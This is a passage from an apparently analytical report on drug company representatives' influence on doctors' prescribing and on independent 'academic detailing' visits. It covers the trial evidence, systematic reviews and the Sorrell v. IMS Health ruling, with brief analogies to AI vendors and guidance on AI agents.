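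Twenty-nine of the 58 studies looked at how representatives' visits related to the amount doctors prescribed. Seventeen consistently found that doctors who got more visits prescribed more of the promoted drug, six had mixed results, five found no relationship, and one didn't use a statistical test. None found that visits reduced prescribing. If visits had no effect, one would expect a few studies to find a reduction by chance, unless researchers or journals had left those results unpublished. Spurling and colleagues suspected some bias of this kind, because studies that published a single analysis reported a link more often than studies that published several.

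The size of the effect varied a great deal. A study of 74,075 US doctors, one of the largest in the review, estimated how many new prescriptions a visit produced for each of three drugs:

| Drug | New prescriptions per visit | Visits needed for one new prescription |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.56 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.32 | 3.11 |
| C | 0.15 | 6.54 |

Visits also had diminishing returns in several studies, so a doctor's tenth visit of the year probably does less than the first.

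Spurling and colleagues tried to combine seven studies into one estimate, but the results varied too much for them to publish an average. They then separated the studies by type of promotion. Doctors who met someone in person, in a visit or at a company's meeting, had about 2.3 times the odds of prescribing the drug that other doctors had. For advertisements and other passive material, the figure was about 1.2, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. These results fit the assumption on which Avorn built academic detailing, that a conversation does more than a leaflet.

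Prescribing more doesn't necessarily mean prescribing worse, and only ten of the 58 studies measured quality. Among 1,434 Dutch general practitioners, those who got more visits from representatives followed guidelines less closely. An Australian survey found no link between visits and prescribing quality, but only 6% of the doctors it approached replied.

A small American study of hospital trainees in 1990 is more instructive than either. Some of the trainees had attended a talk on Lyme disease by an academic who was also a drug company executive, and the researchers asked all of them how they would treat different cases. When the disease had affected the patient's heart, those who had attended were much more likely to choose the company's drug, which was the right answer. A mild case needed a different antibiotic, taken by mouth. None of the 22 who had attended chose an appropriate one,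 while 21% of the 53 who hadn't attended did. The talk seems to have taught trainees when to use the company's drug but not when to use something else.

Spurling and colleagues found no evidence that company information improved prescribing overall, and advised doctors to avoid it until such evidence appeared. They acknowledged that none of the studies they reviewed had measured patients' health. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (2017), a review that left out trainees and covered eight more years of research, reached similar conclusions about the quality and cost of prescribing. It also found similar effects from samples and gifts, which the earlier review had excluded.

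### When representatives carry someone else's message

In the only two randomized trials in the 2010 review, company representatives delivered a message that a public body or university had helped to shape, rather than an ordinary sales pitch. In Britain, a health authority instructed representatives to encourage 40 general practitioners to switch patients from one ulcer drug to a cheaper one, while 39 others had only the usual sales visits. In Canada, a university trained representatives to promote good antibiotic choices for children's ear infections, and the trial compared 641 doctors in the visited group with 574 who got no visits. Prescribing did not change measurably in either trial.

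In an older case, a United States regulator required propoxyphene's main manufacturer to warn doctors about the drug's risks through letters and representatives' visits. Sales had already been falling by about 8% a year. They kept falling at the same rate during the warnings, and the decline stopped when the warnings ended. Refill rates and overdoses didn't change.

The British result may reflect the fact that each doctor got only one visit, and all three results may reflect the absence of the usual gifts and follow-up. Representatives may also have put less effort into a message that earned them nothing. Whatever the reason, these cases give little support for making vendors deliver the safety advice themselves. AI vendors might do better, but the approach should be tested before anyone relies on it.

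### Payments and meals

Research on drug company payments to doctors has grown quickly, helped by a public US database of them. Payments include consulting fees, lecture fees and the sandwiches a representative brings to the office. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020) reports that 67% of all US physicians received at least one payment between 2015 and 2017.

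Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties* describes a systematic review of 36 studies. In 30 of them, every analysis found that doctors who took payments prescribed more, and the other six had mixed results. Of the 101 separate analyses, 89 found a link. Payments were associated with more prescriptions for the paying company's drug, more prescriptions for branded drugs, and higher costs.

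The reviewers thought the payments probably caused at least some of the extra prescribing. Nine studies checked the timing and found it consistent with this. Twenty-five checked whether larger or more frequent payments went with larger differences in prescribing, and found that they did. But 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias. Companies also have good reason to pay doctors whose prescriptions are already rising, which could produce the same patterns even if the payments had no effect.

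An older, cruder study looked at 20 hospital physicians who went on all-expenses-paid trips to vacation sites, hosted by two drug companies. After the trips, prescriptions for one promoted drug rose from 81 to 272, and for another from 34 to 87. The study had no comparison group, so other causes may explain part of the increase, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

It is less clear whether patients are harmed. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* puts personal payments to US physicians at more than $2 billion a year and notes that earlier research had mostly studied switches between equivalent drugs. When a patient takes a branded blood pressure pill instead of an equally good generic, the patient or the insurer pays more, but the patient's health doesn't suffer.

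### Why correlation misleads, and a way around it

Most of this research compares doctors who see many representatives with doctors who see few. But companies choose whom to visit partly by looking at what doctors prescribe. A survey of 1,714 British general practitioners found that those with high prescribing costs had about three times the odds of seeing a representative every week. The visits may have raised their costs, companies may have visited them because their costs were already high, or doctors who like new drugs may also like hearing about them. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

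Simply comparing visited doctors with unvisited ones could also underestimate the effect of visits. Some companies look for "hidden gems", doctors who prescribe little but might change. If representatives concentrate on them, the visited doctors will start out prescribing less than the others.

Following a drug over time doesn't by itself show how much promotion changes prescribing. Companies' spending on promoting alpha-blockers, a class of blood pressure drugs, fell along with prescriptions, but most of both declines came after researchers published evidence of problems with one of the drugs. That evidence gave companies less reason to promote the drug and doctors less reason to prescribe it.

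Larkin and colleagues made a better comparison in a 2017 study. Between 2006 and 2012, some US academic medical centers (hospitals attached to medical schools) restricted visits by representatives. Each center's policy applied to all its doctors, regardless of whether they liked representatives or what they had prescribed before. The researchers used more than 16 million prescriptions to compare 2,126 doctors at 19 centers in five states with 24,593 similar doctors who were not subject to such a policy.

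Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If a promoted drug's market share falls from 20% to 17% at a center that has introduced a policy, and from 20% to 18.5% among the comparison doctors over the same period, the policy's estimated effect is the extra 1.5-point drop. Doctors' lasting habits cancel out because they are the same before and after, and so does any national change, such as the arrival of a new generic, that affects both groups equally.

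Before the policies, the average promoted drug had a 19.3% share of the prescriptions in its class. The restrictions were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, about one-twelfth of that share. The average unpromoted drug gained 0.84 points. Sleep Review quoted Larkin describing this as a switch of about 5% to 10% of prescribing from expensive promoted drugs to cheaper generics. That is a modest change for any one doctor, but the drugs in the study had more than $60 billion in US sales, according to Relias Media's *Does Detailing Change Prescribing Behavior*.

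Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centers that restricted gifts, limited representatives' access and had a way to enforce the rules. It changed significantly at only one of the eight centers with weaker policies. Staff also have to know the rules. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institutions' conflict-of-interest policies.

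Larkin told Relias Media that the study could not definitively prove causation, but that its evidence was as definitive as possible without a randomized trial. That may be a little strong. The policies were not randomly assigned, and a center that tightens its rules on gifts may start encouraging generics in the same year, which would make the restrictions look more effective than they were. On the other hand, no center banned visits completely, so the study probably understates representatives' total effect. It also can't separate the effect of the visits from that of the gifts and samples that came with them. Even so, it is the best evidence on influence, and its estimate of a shift of about a twelfth is more reliable than the larger figures from simple comparisons.

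### Information or persuasion?

Representatives' influence isn't always harmful, because doctors can't prescribe a useful new drug they haven't heard of, and representatives are good at telling them about new drugs. In an industry survey that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, more than half of the highest-prescribing doctors named representatives as their main source of information on new drugs. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found three US studies in which visits, with or without samples, increased the use of new medicines. Doctors, especially those in primary care, took up new medicines more slowly where organizations or regions restricted marketing.

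Slower uptake of a new drug protects patients if the drug later turns out to be dangerous, but delays better treatment if it is a real improvement. Psychiatric News (2017) describes an editorial on the Larkin study in which DeJong and Dudley warned that restricting representatives without replacing the education they offer about new drugs could carry risks. Independent visits are one possible replacement.

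Economists have debated since at least the early 1980s whether visits from drug representatives mainly inform doctors or build loyalty, usually by studying how promotion affects doctors' sensitivity to price. Informative visits should make doctors more willing to switch when a drug gets expensive, because they know of more alternatives, while visits that build loyalty should make them care less about price. The studies in the 2010 review had conflicting results. One, of a single drug in the United States, found that visits made doctors more sensitive to price, while another, of US blood pressure drugs, found the reverse. A later Dutch study of 11 types of drug, which made up more than half of the country's market, also found that promotion made doctors less sensitive. The broadest study therefore suggests that visits mainly build loyalty, but three studies are limited evidence for an industry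 this size.

Promotion may also encourage research. Azoulay's *Do Pharmaceutical Sales Respond to Scientific Evidence* (2002) found that both marketing and clinical trials affected sales of ulcer drugs, with marketing having the larger effect. Good trial results also led companies to market more. A company that can turn a good trial into sales has more reason to run one, so some of the money spent on representatives may benefit patients by leading to new knowledge, but only when the findings help sell a product.

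### What the law allows

By the mid-2000s, some doctors had learned about the trade in prescribing data and were unhappy about it. In 2006 the American Medical Association began letting doctors withhold most of their data from representatives and their direct managers, though more senior staff at the companies could still see it. The industry supported this because it was milder than a law. New Hampshire and Maine passed laws anyway, and Vermont followed in 2007.

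Vermont's law prohibited pharmacies and insurers from selling records that identified the prescriber, or letting anyone use them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Drug companies could not use the records for marketing either. The same act authorized money for a program to teach doctors about cost-effective drugs. The act originally required drug representatives to tell doctors about alternative treatments, but the legislature soon repealed that requirement. Data companies and drug manufacturers sued, arguing that the restriction on data violated the First Amendment.

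In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs. The law let researchers, insurers, journalists and the state use the records, but not drug companies' marketers. Vermont could even give the records to academic groups to argue against branded drugs. In Justice Kennedy's opinion, the Court held that a law that singles out one kind of speaker and one kind of message needs a strong justification, and found Vermont's reasons inadequate. It reasoned that the law did little for doctors' privacy when so many others could see the records, and that doctors who felt harassed could refuse to meet representatives.

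Vermont's other reason was that the data made representatives more effective at selling expensive drugs. Evidence of their influence didn't help the state here, because in Kennedy's view the fact that speech persuades people is no reason to restrict it. Vermont had never argued that the representatives' messages were false or misleading. If the state disliked them, Kennedy wrote, it could "express that view through its own speech", and he pointed to Vermont's own education program as an example.

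Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that the law only withheld data that existed because the government regulates prescriptions. He argued that it did not stop anyone from saying anything, and that courts should judge it as ordinary business regulation. On that view, a state could both reply to the sellers and limit their advantage directly.

The majority's view is the law in the United States, and it probably applies to AI sales too. A state that thinks vendors are pushing AI agents on firms that aren't ready for them would struggle to justify restricting truthful sales pitches, though it could still act against false ones. It would have much more freedom to pay for independent visitors. The ruling constrains governments, so a private hospital or firm can still turn salespeople away. Other countries have their own rules on commercial speech.

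Replying to sellers takes money and staff, which a state may lack even if it wins the argument for its own speech. The Court's opinion cites evidence that counter-detailers in Pennsylvania used state data to choose which doctors to visit. It also cites the director of the Office of Vermont Health Access, who said the office collected the same kind of data but had no counter-detailing effort at the time.

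## How does an independent visit to a doctor work?

A state that wants to send its own visitors to doctors to counter drug representatives has to do most of the work before the first visit. Someone must choose a prescribing problem, find out why doctors prescribe that way, decide what the evidence supports, and train a visitor to explain it in the few minutes a doctor can spare. Soumerai and Avorn described this process in 1990, drawing on interviews with former drug representatives and on their own trials in five states.

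### Choosing the problem

An independent program has no product to sell, so it has to pick its own goal. Soumerai and Avorn advised starting with a specific decision that doctors often get wrong and for which a clear alternative exists. Tetracycline was a good candidate because it can permanently discolor children's developing teeth, yet more than a quarter of office-based doctors in Tennessee had prescribed it to young children, as Soumerai, McLaughlin and Avorn reported in *Improving Drug Prescribing in Primary Care* (1989), a review of 44 studies. Researchers identified these doctors from claims to Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. The goal was for doctors to prescribe young children a safer antibiotic instead of tetracycline, and progress was easy to measure by counting prescriptions.

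Some prescribing problems don't need a visit. Doctors and nurses at one American health plan sometimes forgot to treat confirmed strep throat. When the plan's computer began printing reminders, the share of untreated patients fell from over 10% to about 3%, and it went back up as soon as the reminders stopped. The staff had already agreed on the treatment standard, so a visitor would have told them what they already knew. A visit makes more sense when a doctor believes something mistaken, or has a reason for the habit that a reminder won't address.

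The program then chooses which doctors to visit. Like drug companies, Soumerai and Avorn favored visiting doctors who prescribe a lot of the drug in question. In their trial, heavy prescribers cut back by the same proportion as lighter ones, so each visit to a heavy prescriber changed more prescriptions.

### Finding out why doctors do it

Drug companies study doctors' motives before they write a sales pitch, and Soumerai and Avorn thought educators should too. Ordinary medical education assumes that a doctor who learns the facts will act on them. But information about how well aspirin works is of little use to a doctor who prescribes stronger painkillers because patients ask for them.

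One suggestion is to hold small group discussions with doctors, led by someone skilled enough to draw out reasons for prescribing that they may not like to admit. For example, some doctors gave tranquilizers to confused elderly patients because nursing home staff wanted them quiet. Doctors who volunteer for a discussion may not be typical, so the program should hold several and survey a broader sample as well.

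These inquiries can change what the program offers. Some doctors knew that a drug did little, but prescribed it as a placebo or to satisfy the patient. For these doctors, the Harvard team wrote a leaflet addressed to patients with poor circulation in the legs. It had a space where the doctor could "prescribe" a program of short walks instead of vasodilators. The leaflet also followed another of the 1990 principles, to offer a practical alternative, because people give up a habit more easily when they have something to replace it with.

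### From the evidence to a leaflet

Alosa Health's physician advisers review the latest clinical trials, professional guidelines and epidemiological studies, and the organization condenses the results into material a busy clinician can use. Most of the evidence is never discussed in the visit. Soumerai and Avorn advised building a visit around a few main points and repeating them, because listeners remember only a few points no matter how many they hear. Drug representatives do the same, and rarely promote more than two or three products at a time.

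A key message should tell the doctor to do something specific. *AD 101* (Alward and Kinkhabwala, 2025), a training session for the National Resource Center for Academic Detailing (NaRCAD), gives the example of screening all patients over 65 with a gait and mobility test. Such messages can be hard to write. *A pilot study evaluating alternative approaches of academic detailing* (Hartung, Hamer and colleagues, 2012) lists the messages that a pharmacist took to four rural clinics in Oregon. One was that doctors should always take patients off benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, gradually. Another was that all sleeping pills seemed to work about equally well. A doctor can act on the first immediately, but has to work out from the second that the cheapest pill will probably do.

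The Harvard team called its leaflets "un-advertisements". They had color printing, large headlines and professionally drawn graphs, and they cited the research. The front of one leaflet for nursing homes had a photograph promoting a gentle touch at bedtime as an alternative to sedatives, and the back gave practical advice, such as avoiding caffeine and daytime naps. The team also considered, but never used, a sample pack labeled as the best antibiotic treatment for viral respiratory infections. The pack would have been empty because antibiotics don't work against viruses.

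### Training the visitor

The Harvard program's visitors were pharmacists with doctorates, mostly junior faculty at pharmacy schools. They studied a manual on the drugs and on persuasion, then had about two days of formal training. They watched videotapes of a former drug representative trying to persuade Avorn, who played a hostile doctor, an indifferent one and a receptive one. They spent about half a day practicing on each other on camera, then tried the presentation on doctors outside the study. After each visit in the trial, they filled in a form about how receptive the doctor had been and what had gone wrong. The project's director used these forms to help visitors who were struggling.

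Drug representatives in a European survey had trained for an average of 14 weeks. The pharmacists needed just two days of training because they already knew the pharmacology and discussed only three kinds of drug.

### The visit itself

Alward and Kinkhabwala put the length of a visit today at about 20 minutes and divide it into six steps:

1. Introduction
2. Questions about the doctor's needs and current practice
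3. Key message
4. Objections
5. Summary
6. Commitment to a specific change

Visitors have to establish credibility quickly when they introduce themselves. Mizroch and McWeeney (2024), in *Insightful Conversations*, advised visitors to give their name, qualifications and employer, partly so that the doctor doesn't mistake them for a drug representative. Soumerai and Avorn thought a neutral sponsor gave independent programs an important advantage, because doctors know that a company's representative has something to sell.

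The questions let the visitor fit the message to the doctor's own reasons, and they involve the doctor more than a lecture would. Too many questions can make doctors feel that the visitor is wasting their time or testing them.

Presenting both sides matters most when the doctor already knows the other side. Soumerai and Avorn wanted doctors at a teaching hospital to use the antibiotic gentamicin instead of a similar one, tobramycin. The doctors had accepted a marketing claim that tobramycin was less harmful to the kidneys. The visitors raised the claim themselves and brought studies that found no meaningful difference. If the visitors had not mentioned it, doctors who believed the claim would have had a reason to distrust everything else the visitors said.

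Doctors often object because of time, staff or money, and sometimes because they don't believe the evidence. Mizroch and McWeeney described doctors who don't want to prescribe PrEP, medication that prevents HIV, because they think it gives patients permission to have unprotected sex. The visitor first acknowledges the concern, then explains that patients on PrEP come in for frequent tests, so the doctor can treat other infections before they spread.

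At the end, the visitor asks the doctor to do something small and specific. Alward and Kinkhabwala's example is to try a screening tool on the next three patients over 65, with a call two weeks later to see how it went. This looks a lot like a sales technique that Soumerai and Avorn criticized, in which a representative invites a doctor to test a drug on a few patients and see how well it works. However, three patients are enough for a doctor to learn whether a screening tool fits into a busy morning, but too few to learn whether a drug works.

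The visitor then returns to discuss problems, praise what has gone well and repeat the message. In the Harvard trial, doctors who had two visits changed their prescribing about twice as much as those who had one, according to *Predictors of physician prescribing change in an educational experiment* (1987). The total time spent with the doctor made no difference, which suggests that two short visits work better than one long one. But the trial didn't randomly assign doctors to one visit or two, and those who agreed to a second may have been more willing to change.

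### A visit about one drug

Suppose that in the early 1980s a pharmacist from the Harvard program visits a family doctor in Vermont who often prescribes the painkiller propoxyphene. The conversation is invented, but the program did target this drug, and its researchers described the obstacles the pharmacist meets.

The pharmacist says she works with Harvard Medical School and has nothing to sell, then asks what the doctor usually gives patients with back pain. He says he gives them propoxyphene, because patients ask for it and aspirin upsets some people's stomachs. She was ready to explain that propoxyphene is only marginally effective. His answer suggests that he may already know this and that his real difficulty is with patients who expect a prescription.

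She agrees that aspirin doesn't suit everyone and suggests acetaminophen for those patients. Using the leaflet, she recommends starting with one of these drugs and not refilling propoxyphene automatically, because patients can become dependent on it or overdose. The doctor objects that Medicaid may not pay for over-the-counter drugs, and that patients will feel he has sent them away with nothing. She can't change what Medicaid covers, but she can give him a patient leaflet with a space for the drug, the dose and when to call the office, so that patients leave with something in writing. He agrees to try this with his next five patients who have new back pain. He isn't ready to take long-term users off propoxyphene, and she doesn't press him.

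When the visitor returns a few weeks later, three of the five patients have done well. The other two called to ask for propoxyphene, and the doctor gave in to one. They discuss what he might have told that patient, and she congratulates him on the other four. Then she repeats her two points and leaves. If he had said at the start that he thought propoxyphene was safe, she would have spent the first visit on the risk of overdose.

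### The first large trial

Avorn and Soumerai (1983) reported the first large trial of visits like this one in *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*. They used a year of Medicaid claims from Arkansas, New Hampshire, Vermont and Washington, D.C., to find 435 doctors who prescribed moderate or large amounts of at least one of three kinds of drug. These were propoxyphene; vasodilators, which doctors prescribed for senility and for leg pain from poor circulation, though they worked for neither; and cephalexin, an effective but expensive antibiotic that doctors overused.

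The trial randomly assigned the doctors to three groups:

- Control: no printed material and no visits.
- Print only (132 doctors): a drug bulletin by mail, which for some doctors came with six un-advertisements.
- Visits: printed material plus two visits from one of seven pharmacists.

Soumerai and colleagues report that 92% of the doctors in the visit group agreed to meet the pharmacist. The researchers compared the number of tablets and capsules each doctor prescribed through Medicaid in the nine months before the program and the nine months after. The visited doctors reduced their prescribing of the target drugs by 14% compared with the control group. If the visits had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 trials.

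The reduction lasted at least nine months from the start of the program, but the trial can't show whether it lasted for years. It was similar for older and younger doctors, specialists and generalists, and doctors in towns and in the countryside. The researchers also checked whether doctors had switched to other unsuitable drugs. The only change they detected was some increase in prescriptions for aspirin, which the program had recommended in place of propoxyphene, and that may have been due to chance.

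The result has limits because Avorn and Soumerai were testing their own method and measured prescriptions, not patients' health. They also chose doctors who had plenty of room to improve, and later trials have found smaller effects on average. But the data came from insurance claims, not doctors' own accounts, so doctors could not have skewed the result by misreporting their prescriptions to please a friendly pharmacist.

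### What the leaflets did on their own

Doctors who received only printed material prescribed about 4% less of the target drugs than the control group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The leaflets were attractive, came from Harvard and went to doctors whose records showed they prescribed the drugs. A brochure in a similar trial in Tennessee had no detectable effect either, and only about a third of the doctors seemed to have kept it.

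In the 1989 review, printed material alone didn't work in any adequately controlled study, but appeared to work in every study without proper controls. Prescribing was often improving anyway, for other reasons, and without a comparison group the improvement was mistaken for an effect of the leaflet. An agency that publishes guidance and then sees practice improve could easily make the same mistake.

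Warnings about serious dangers may be an exception. In Sweden, a national committee wrote to all doctors about dipyrone, a drug that could cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Spending on the drug fell by 60%, and cases of the blood disorder fell by 80%. But medical journals and the popular press covered the danger at the same time, so the letters may not have caused most of these declines. The American warnings about propoxyphene had no such effect.

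This is discouraging for public guidance on AI, such as the six agencies' advice on AI agents. The Harvard leaflets were mailed to doctors who needed them, while deployers have to look for official guidance. Deployers who look for it may be readier to act than a doctor opening unrequested mail, so the 4% figure isn't a forecast for AI. But the trial does suggest that good content and a respected author are not enough. Publishing guidance is still worthwhile because it costs so little and gives a visitor something to leave behind. *Professional medical education approaches* (Lyu and Li, 2023) also cites a systematic review in which distributing educational material improved professional practice by about 2%.

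### Who makes the best visitor?

In the Tennessee trial, also published in 1983, a Vanderbilt University team sent experienced doctors, whom it called physician-counselors, and a pharmacist who had recently graduated with honors. Each targeted doctor had one conversation of less than 15 minutes. The visitors didn't bring up the doctor's own prescribing unless the doctor asked why the program had chosen to visit them.

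The targets included three antibiotics that office doctors should rarely or never have prescribed: chloramphenicol, clindamycin, and tetracycline for children. Prescribing of these drugs was already falling across the state, and the results below show the change beyond that trend.

| Visitor | Doctors prescribing the drugs | Patients per doctor receiving them | Prescriptions per doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
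| Pharmacist | No significant change | No significant change | Down 34% |
| Physician-counselor | Down 18% | Down 44% | Down 54% |

The physician-counselors clearly did better, but we can't tell from the trial whether this was because they were doctors. There was only one pharmacist, so her results may reflect her inexperience or manner rather than her profession. Soumerai and colleagues also noted that she was a woman and the physician-counselors were men, which may have affected how doctors received her. She visited each doctor once, while the Harvard pharmacists, who succeeded, visited twice. The Tennessee researchers compared large regions instead of randomly assigning individual doctors to groups, and the regions may have differed in other ways.

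The Tennessee team followed the doctors for longer than the Harvard team did. Inappropriate prescribing fell by an average of 55% in the first year after a physician-counselor's visit, but by only 29% in the second. The effect lasted a long time for a 15-minute conversation, but the smaller reduction in the second year suggests that a program would need to repeat the visits.

Visits by a senior doctor had less effect on diazepam, the sedative sold as Valium. Overall prescribing fell no faster among the 43 visited doctors than among 142 others, though long-term use fell 18% relative to the comparison group. It may be easier to persuade doctors not to start children on tetracycline than to stop supplying a drug their patients already rely on.

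For *Key Features of Academic Detailing* (2016), Yeh, Van Hoof and Fischer asked a panel of 20 experts who should make the visits. Of those who answered, 83% rated doctors or pharmacists as critical to the job, and they ranked nurses lower. The panel included ten pharmacists and five doctors, so this result isn't very surprising. Alosa Health also employs nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The panel agreed unanimously that visitors need training in communication, but did not agree on how long a visit should last or how many there should be.

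Another option is to recruit local doctors whom colleagues already ask for advice. In one study of six community hospitals, such doctors recommended better arthritis treatment during ordinary consultations, and their colleagues prescribed fewer steroids and more aspirin. The comparison hospitals were not equivalent, so the result is only suggestive.

Visits may not always have to be in person. In the Oregon pilot, two clinics had face-to-face visits, one had them by video, and one used online lessons with the pharmacist available for questions. About 90% of the clinicians who answered the survey were satisfied overall, but only 58% to 70% said they would probably take part if all the formats were remote. The pilot covered only four clinics and had no data on prescribing, so it can't show whether remote visits change practice less, but it suggests that clinicians would be less willing to have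 them.

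## How much do independent visits change prescribing?

Independent visits usually change prescribing by a few percentage points, and in many trials they have changed nothing. Since the 1983 trial, researchers have tested visits in family practices, hospitals and nursing homes on five continents. Two large reviews cover most of this work and report effects of fairly similar size, but they explain much less about why some programs succeed and others fail.

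### What the two reviews found

The first is a Cochrane review by O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues, *Educational outreach visits* (2007). It covers 69 randomized trials with more than 15,000 health professionals, mostly in primary care. The main estimate comes from 28 trials that compared visits with no visits. The reviewers adjusted for differences that existed before the visits, much as Larkin and colleagues did in their study of academic medical centers.

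The median improvement in prescribing was 4.8 percentage points. The middle half of results ran from 3.0 to 6.5 points, a narrow range for trials of different drugs in different countries. For other kinds of work, such as preventive care and advice on quitting smoking, the median was 6.0 points, but the middle half ran from 3.6 to 16.0. Advice about AI would be more like this second group, so its effect would be harder to predict.

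SUPPORT Summaries' *Do educational outreach visits improve health professional practice and patient outcomes?* (2016), a digest of the Cochrane review, rates the certainty of the evidence as high for prescribing and moderate for other practices.

*Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, a later review by Rome, Dancel, Avorn and colleagues, covers 118 studies published between April 2007 and the end of 2022. Fifty-six of them had no comparison group. Leaflets also seemed to work in studies without one, but not in better studies. The reviewers therefore based their main results on the 36 studies with the lowest risk of bias, 32 of which were randomized trials.

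These 36 studies measured 67 prescribing outcomes, and the reviewers could calculate a change in percentage points for 57 of them. The median change was 4.0 points in the intended direction. About a quarter of the outcomes improved by less than 0.3 points or got worse, and another quarter improved by more than 11.3 points. The randomized trials alone had a median of 4.7, almost the same as in the Cochrane review.

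The review's abstract emphasizes that 25 of the 36 studies (69%) had a statistically significant improvement, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, in at least one outcome. This count is generous because a study that measures four outcomes has four chances to show an improvement. Of the 67 outcomes measured, 36 (54%) improved significantly. In 18 studies every outcome improved significantly, and in 11 none did.

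### What four points means for 1,000 patients

If doctors would normally give the recommended drug to 500 of 1,000 patients who face the same choice of treatment, they would give it to 540 after a program with the median effect. On average, a doctor with 25 such patients would treat one of them differently. The middle half of the results in the 2025 review ranged from 3 to 113 extra patients per 1,000.

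If the drug prevented one heart attack for every 50 people who took it, treating those 40 additional patients would prevent slightly less than one heart attack on average. A benefit that small is hard to detect, and according to SUPPORT Summaries, the 12 trials in the Cochrane review that looked at patients' health were largely inconclusive, probably because they were too small. The case that visits help patients therefore rests mostly on separate evidence that the recommended drugs work.

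A change of a few percentage points can still matter a lot when the practice is dangerous and uncommon. In a Scottish trial in the 2025 review, 34 practices received an hour's session with a pharmacist, regular newsletters, software to find patients at risk, and small payments for reviewing those patients' records. High-risk prescribing of anti-inflammatory painkillers and drugs that prevent clots fell by only 1.5 points, but the odds that a patient would get such a prescription fell by more than a third.

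A four-point change is also consistent with what we know about drug representatives. When American academic medical centers restricted representatives' visits, the market share of promoted drugs fell by 1.67 percentage points. The two figures measure different things, but neither kind of visit seems to change more than a small part of what a doctor prescribes.

### Individual visits and added measures

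Rome and colleagues also compared types of program. More than two-thirds of the 36 studies tested visits combined with something else. The most common addition was audit and feedback, which means showing professionals data on their own past practice, often alongside their peers' data or a standard. Others included automatic warnings in patient-record software, letters to patients, and a nurse or pharmacist who worked inside the practice to find patients who needed a change.

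| Type of program | Outcomes that improved significantly | Median change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Individual visits | 20 of 29 (69%) | 6.8 |
| Group meetings, a mixture, or not stated | 16 of 38 (42%) | 3.0 |
| Visits plus at least one other measure | 26 of 38 (68%) | 5.4 |
| Visits alone | 10 of 29 (34%) | 1.6 |

The table suggests, but doesn't prove, that a program should see doctors one at a time and add feedback or alerts. Programs weren't randomly assigned to use individual visits. They also differed in their drugs, countries, visitors and starting points, and a well-funded team may be able to afford both individual visits and a better program generally.

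There are statistical reasons for caution too. One study could supply up to four outcomes, so a single failed program might count as four failures. The reviewers compared programs on seven characteristics, and even if none mattered, there was about a 30% chance that at least one would appear significant. The result for individual visits only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The result for added measures was stronger, but for both comparisons the differences in the size of the change could easily have been due to chance.

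### Putting the comparisons to the test

Random assignment gives a better comparison of individual and group visits. *Academic Detailing Compared with Group Meetings to Change Drug Prescribing* (Langaas, Salvesen and colleagues, 2024) describes a government-funded program in central Norway that encouraged general practitioners to keep metformin as the first drug for type 2 diabetes. Municipalities were randomly assigned to individual visits, group meetings at the clinic with the same content, or neither.

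In the following year, metformin prescribing rose by 5.9% among doctors who had individual visits and by 4.9% among those in group meetings, and did not change among the rest. These are relative increases in volume, so they aren't comparable with the percentage points in the reviews. The difference between the two kinds of visit could easily have been due to chance. Group meetings lasted 46 minutes on average and had between four and five doctors, so they took about ten minutes of the visitor's time per doctor, compared with 26 for an individual visit.

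Group meetings also had an unplanned effect on insulin prescribing, which rose by 19.1% after them but by only 3.2% after individual visits. Langaas and colleagues suggested that doctors who talked to each other about insulin might have become more confident in using it, but that a policy change at a local hospital could also explain the rise.

They found only three earlier trials that had made the same comparison for prescribing. Individual visits did better in a Spanish trial on anti-inflammatory painkillers. There was no significant difference in a Dutch trial or in a trial on blood pressure drugs, although the effect of individual visits may have lasted longer in the blood pressure trial. So only one of four direct tests clearly favored individual visits, which is weaker support than the 69% and 42% in the table suggest.

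Similarly, researchers can test what a visit adds to another measure by giving all doctors that measure and only some of them the visit. A trial in the 2025 review made this comparison in 14 American internal medicine practices, aiming to reduce prescriptions for heavily marketed sleeping pills. Some practices continued as usual, some got computer alerts when a doctor prescribed one of the pills, and some got the alerts plus a 45-minute group session with an experienced physician.

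Prescribing of the marketed pills rose by 31% in the practices that carried on as usual. It stayed level in both groups with alerts, and adding the group session made no detectable difference. This is close to a direct test of alerts against drug company marketing, and the alerts worked without any help from the visitor.

*The use of external change agents to promote quality improvement*, a systematic review, describes a similar result at 15 clinics in one American health plan. Alerts led to 14.9% fewer prescriptions for drugs that interact badly, and adding group sessions did not reduce them further. Both trials tested group sessions, so individual visits might have done more.

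Visits have also added little to feedback. In two Irish trials with 98 practices, doctors who were mailed a report on their own prescribing did as well as those who got the report and a visit. However, the visitor was the research coordinator, not a pharmacist or doctor. In 42 Connecticut nursing homes, adding visits to printed materials and regular feedback did not reduce antipsychotic use.

Mailed feedback may not do much either. *General practitioners' awareness of their own drug prescribing profiles after postal feedback* describes an earlier finding that such feedback had no effect on how much doctors prescribed in 13 drug groups, even though local general practitioners had started the project. The Cochrane reviewers judged visits slightly better than feedback, but SUPPORT Summaries rates the certainty of that evidence as low.

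The additions to visits that improved care more involved another person doing some of the work. One trial in the Cochrane review compared visits alone with visits plus a coordinator for preventive care, and the coordinator improved the care of patients at risk of heart disease by 39%. In a Boston trial of opioid prescribing, every doctor had an electronic registry of patients, and some also had a nurse to help manage the prescriptions and a session with an expert. These doctors followed the prescribing guidelines 29 percentage points more often than the others, although early refills didn't fall. We can't know how much of this was due to the expert's session, but the expert came once and the nurse was there every week.

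### Three programs that changed nothing

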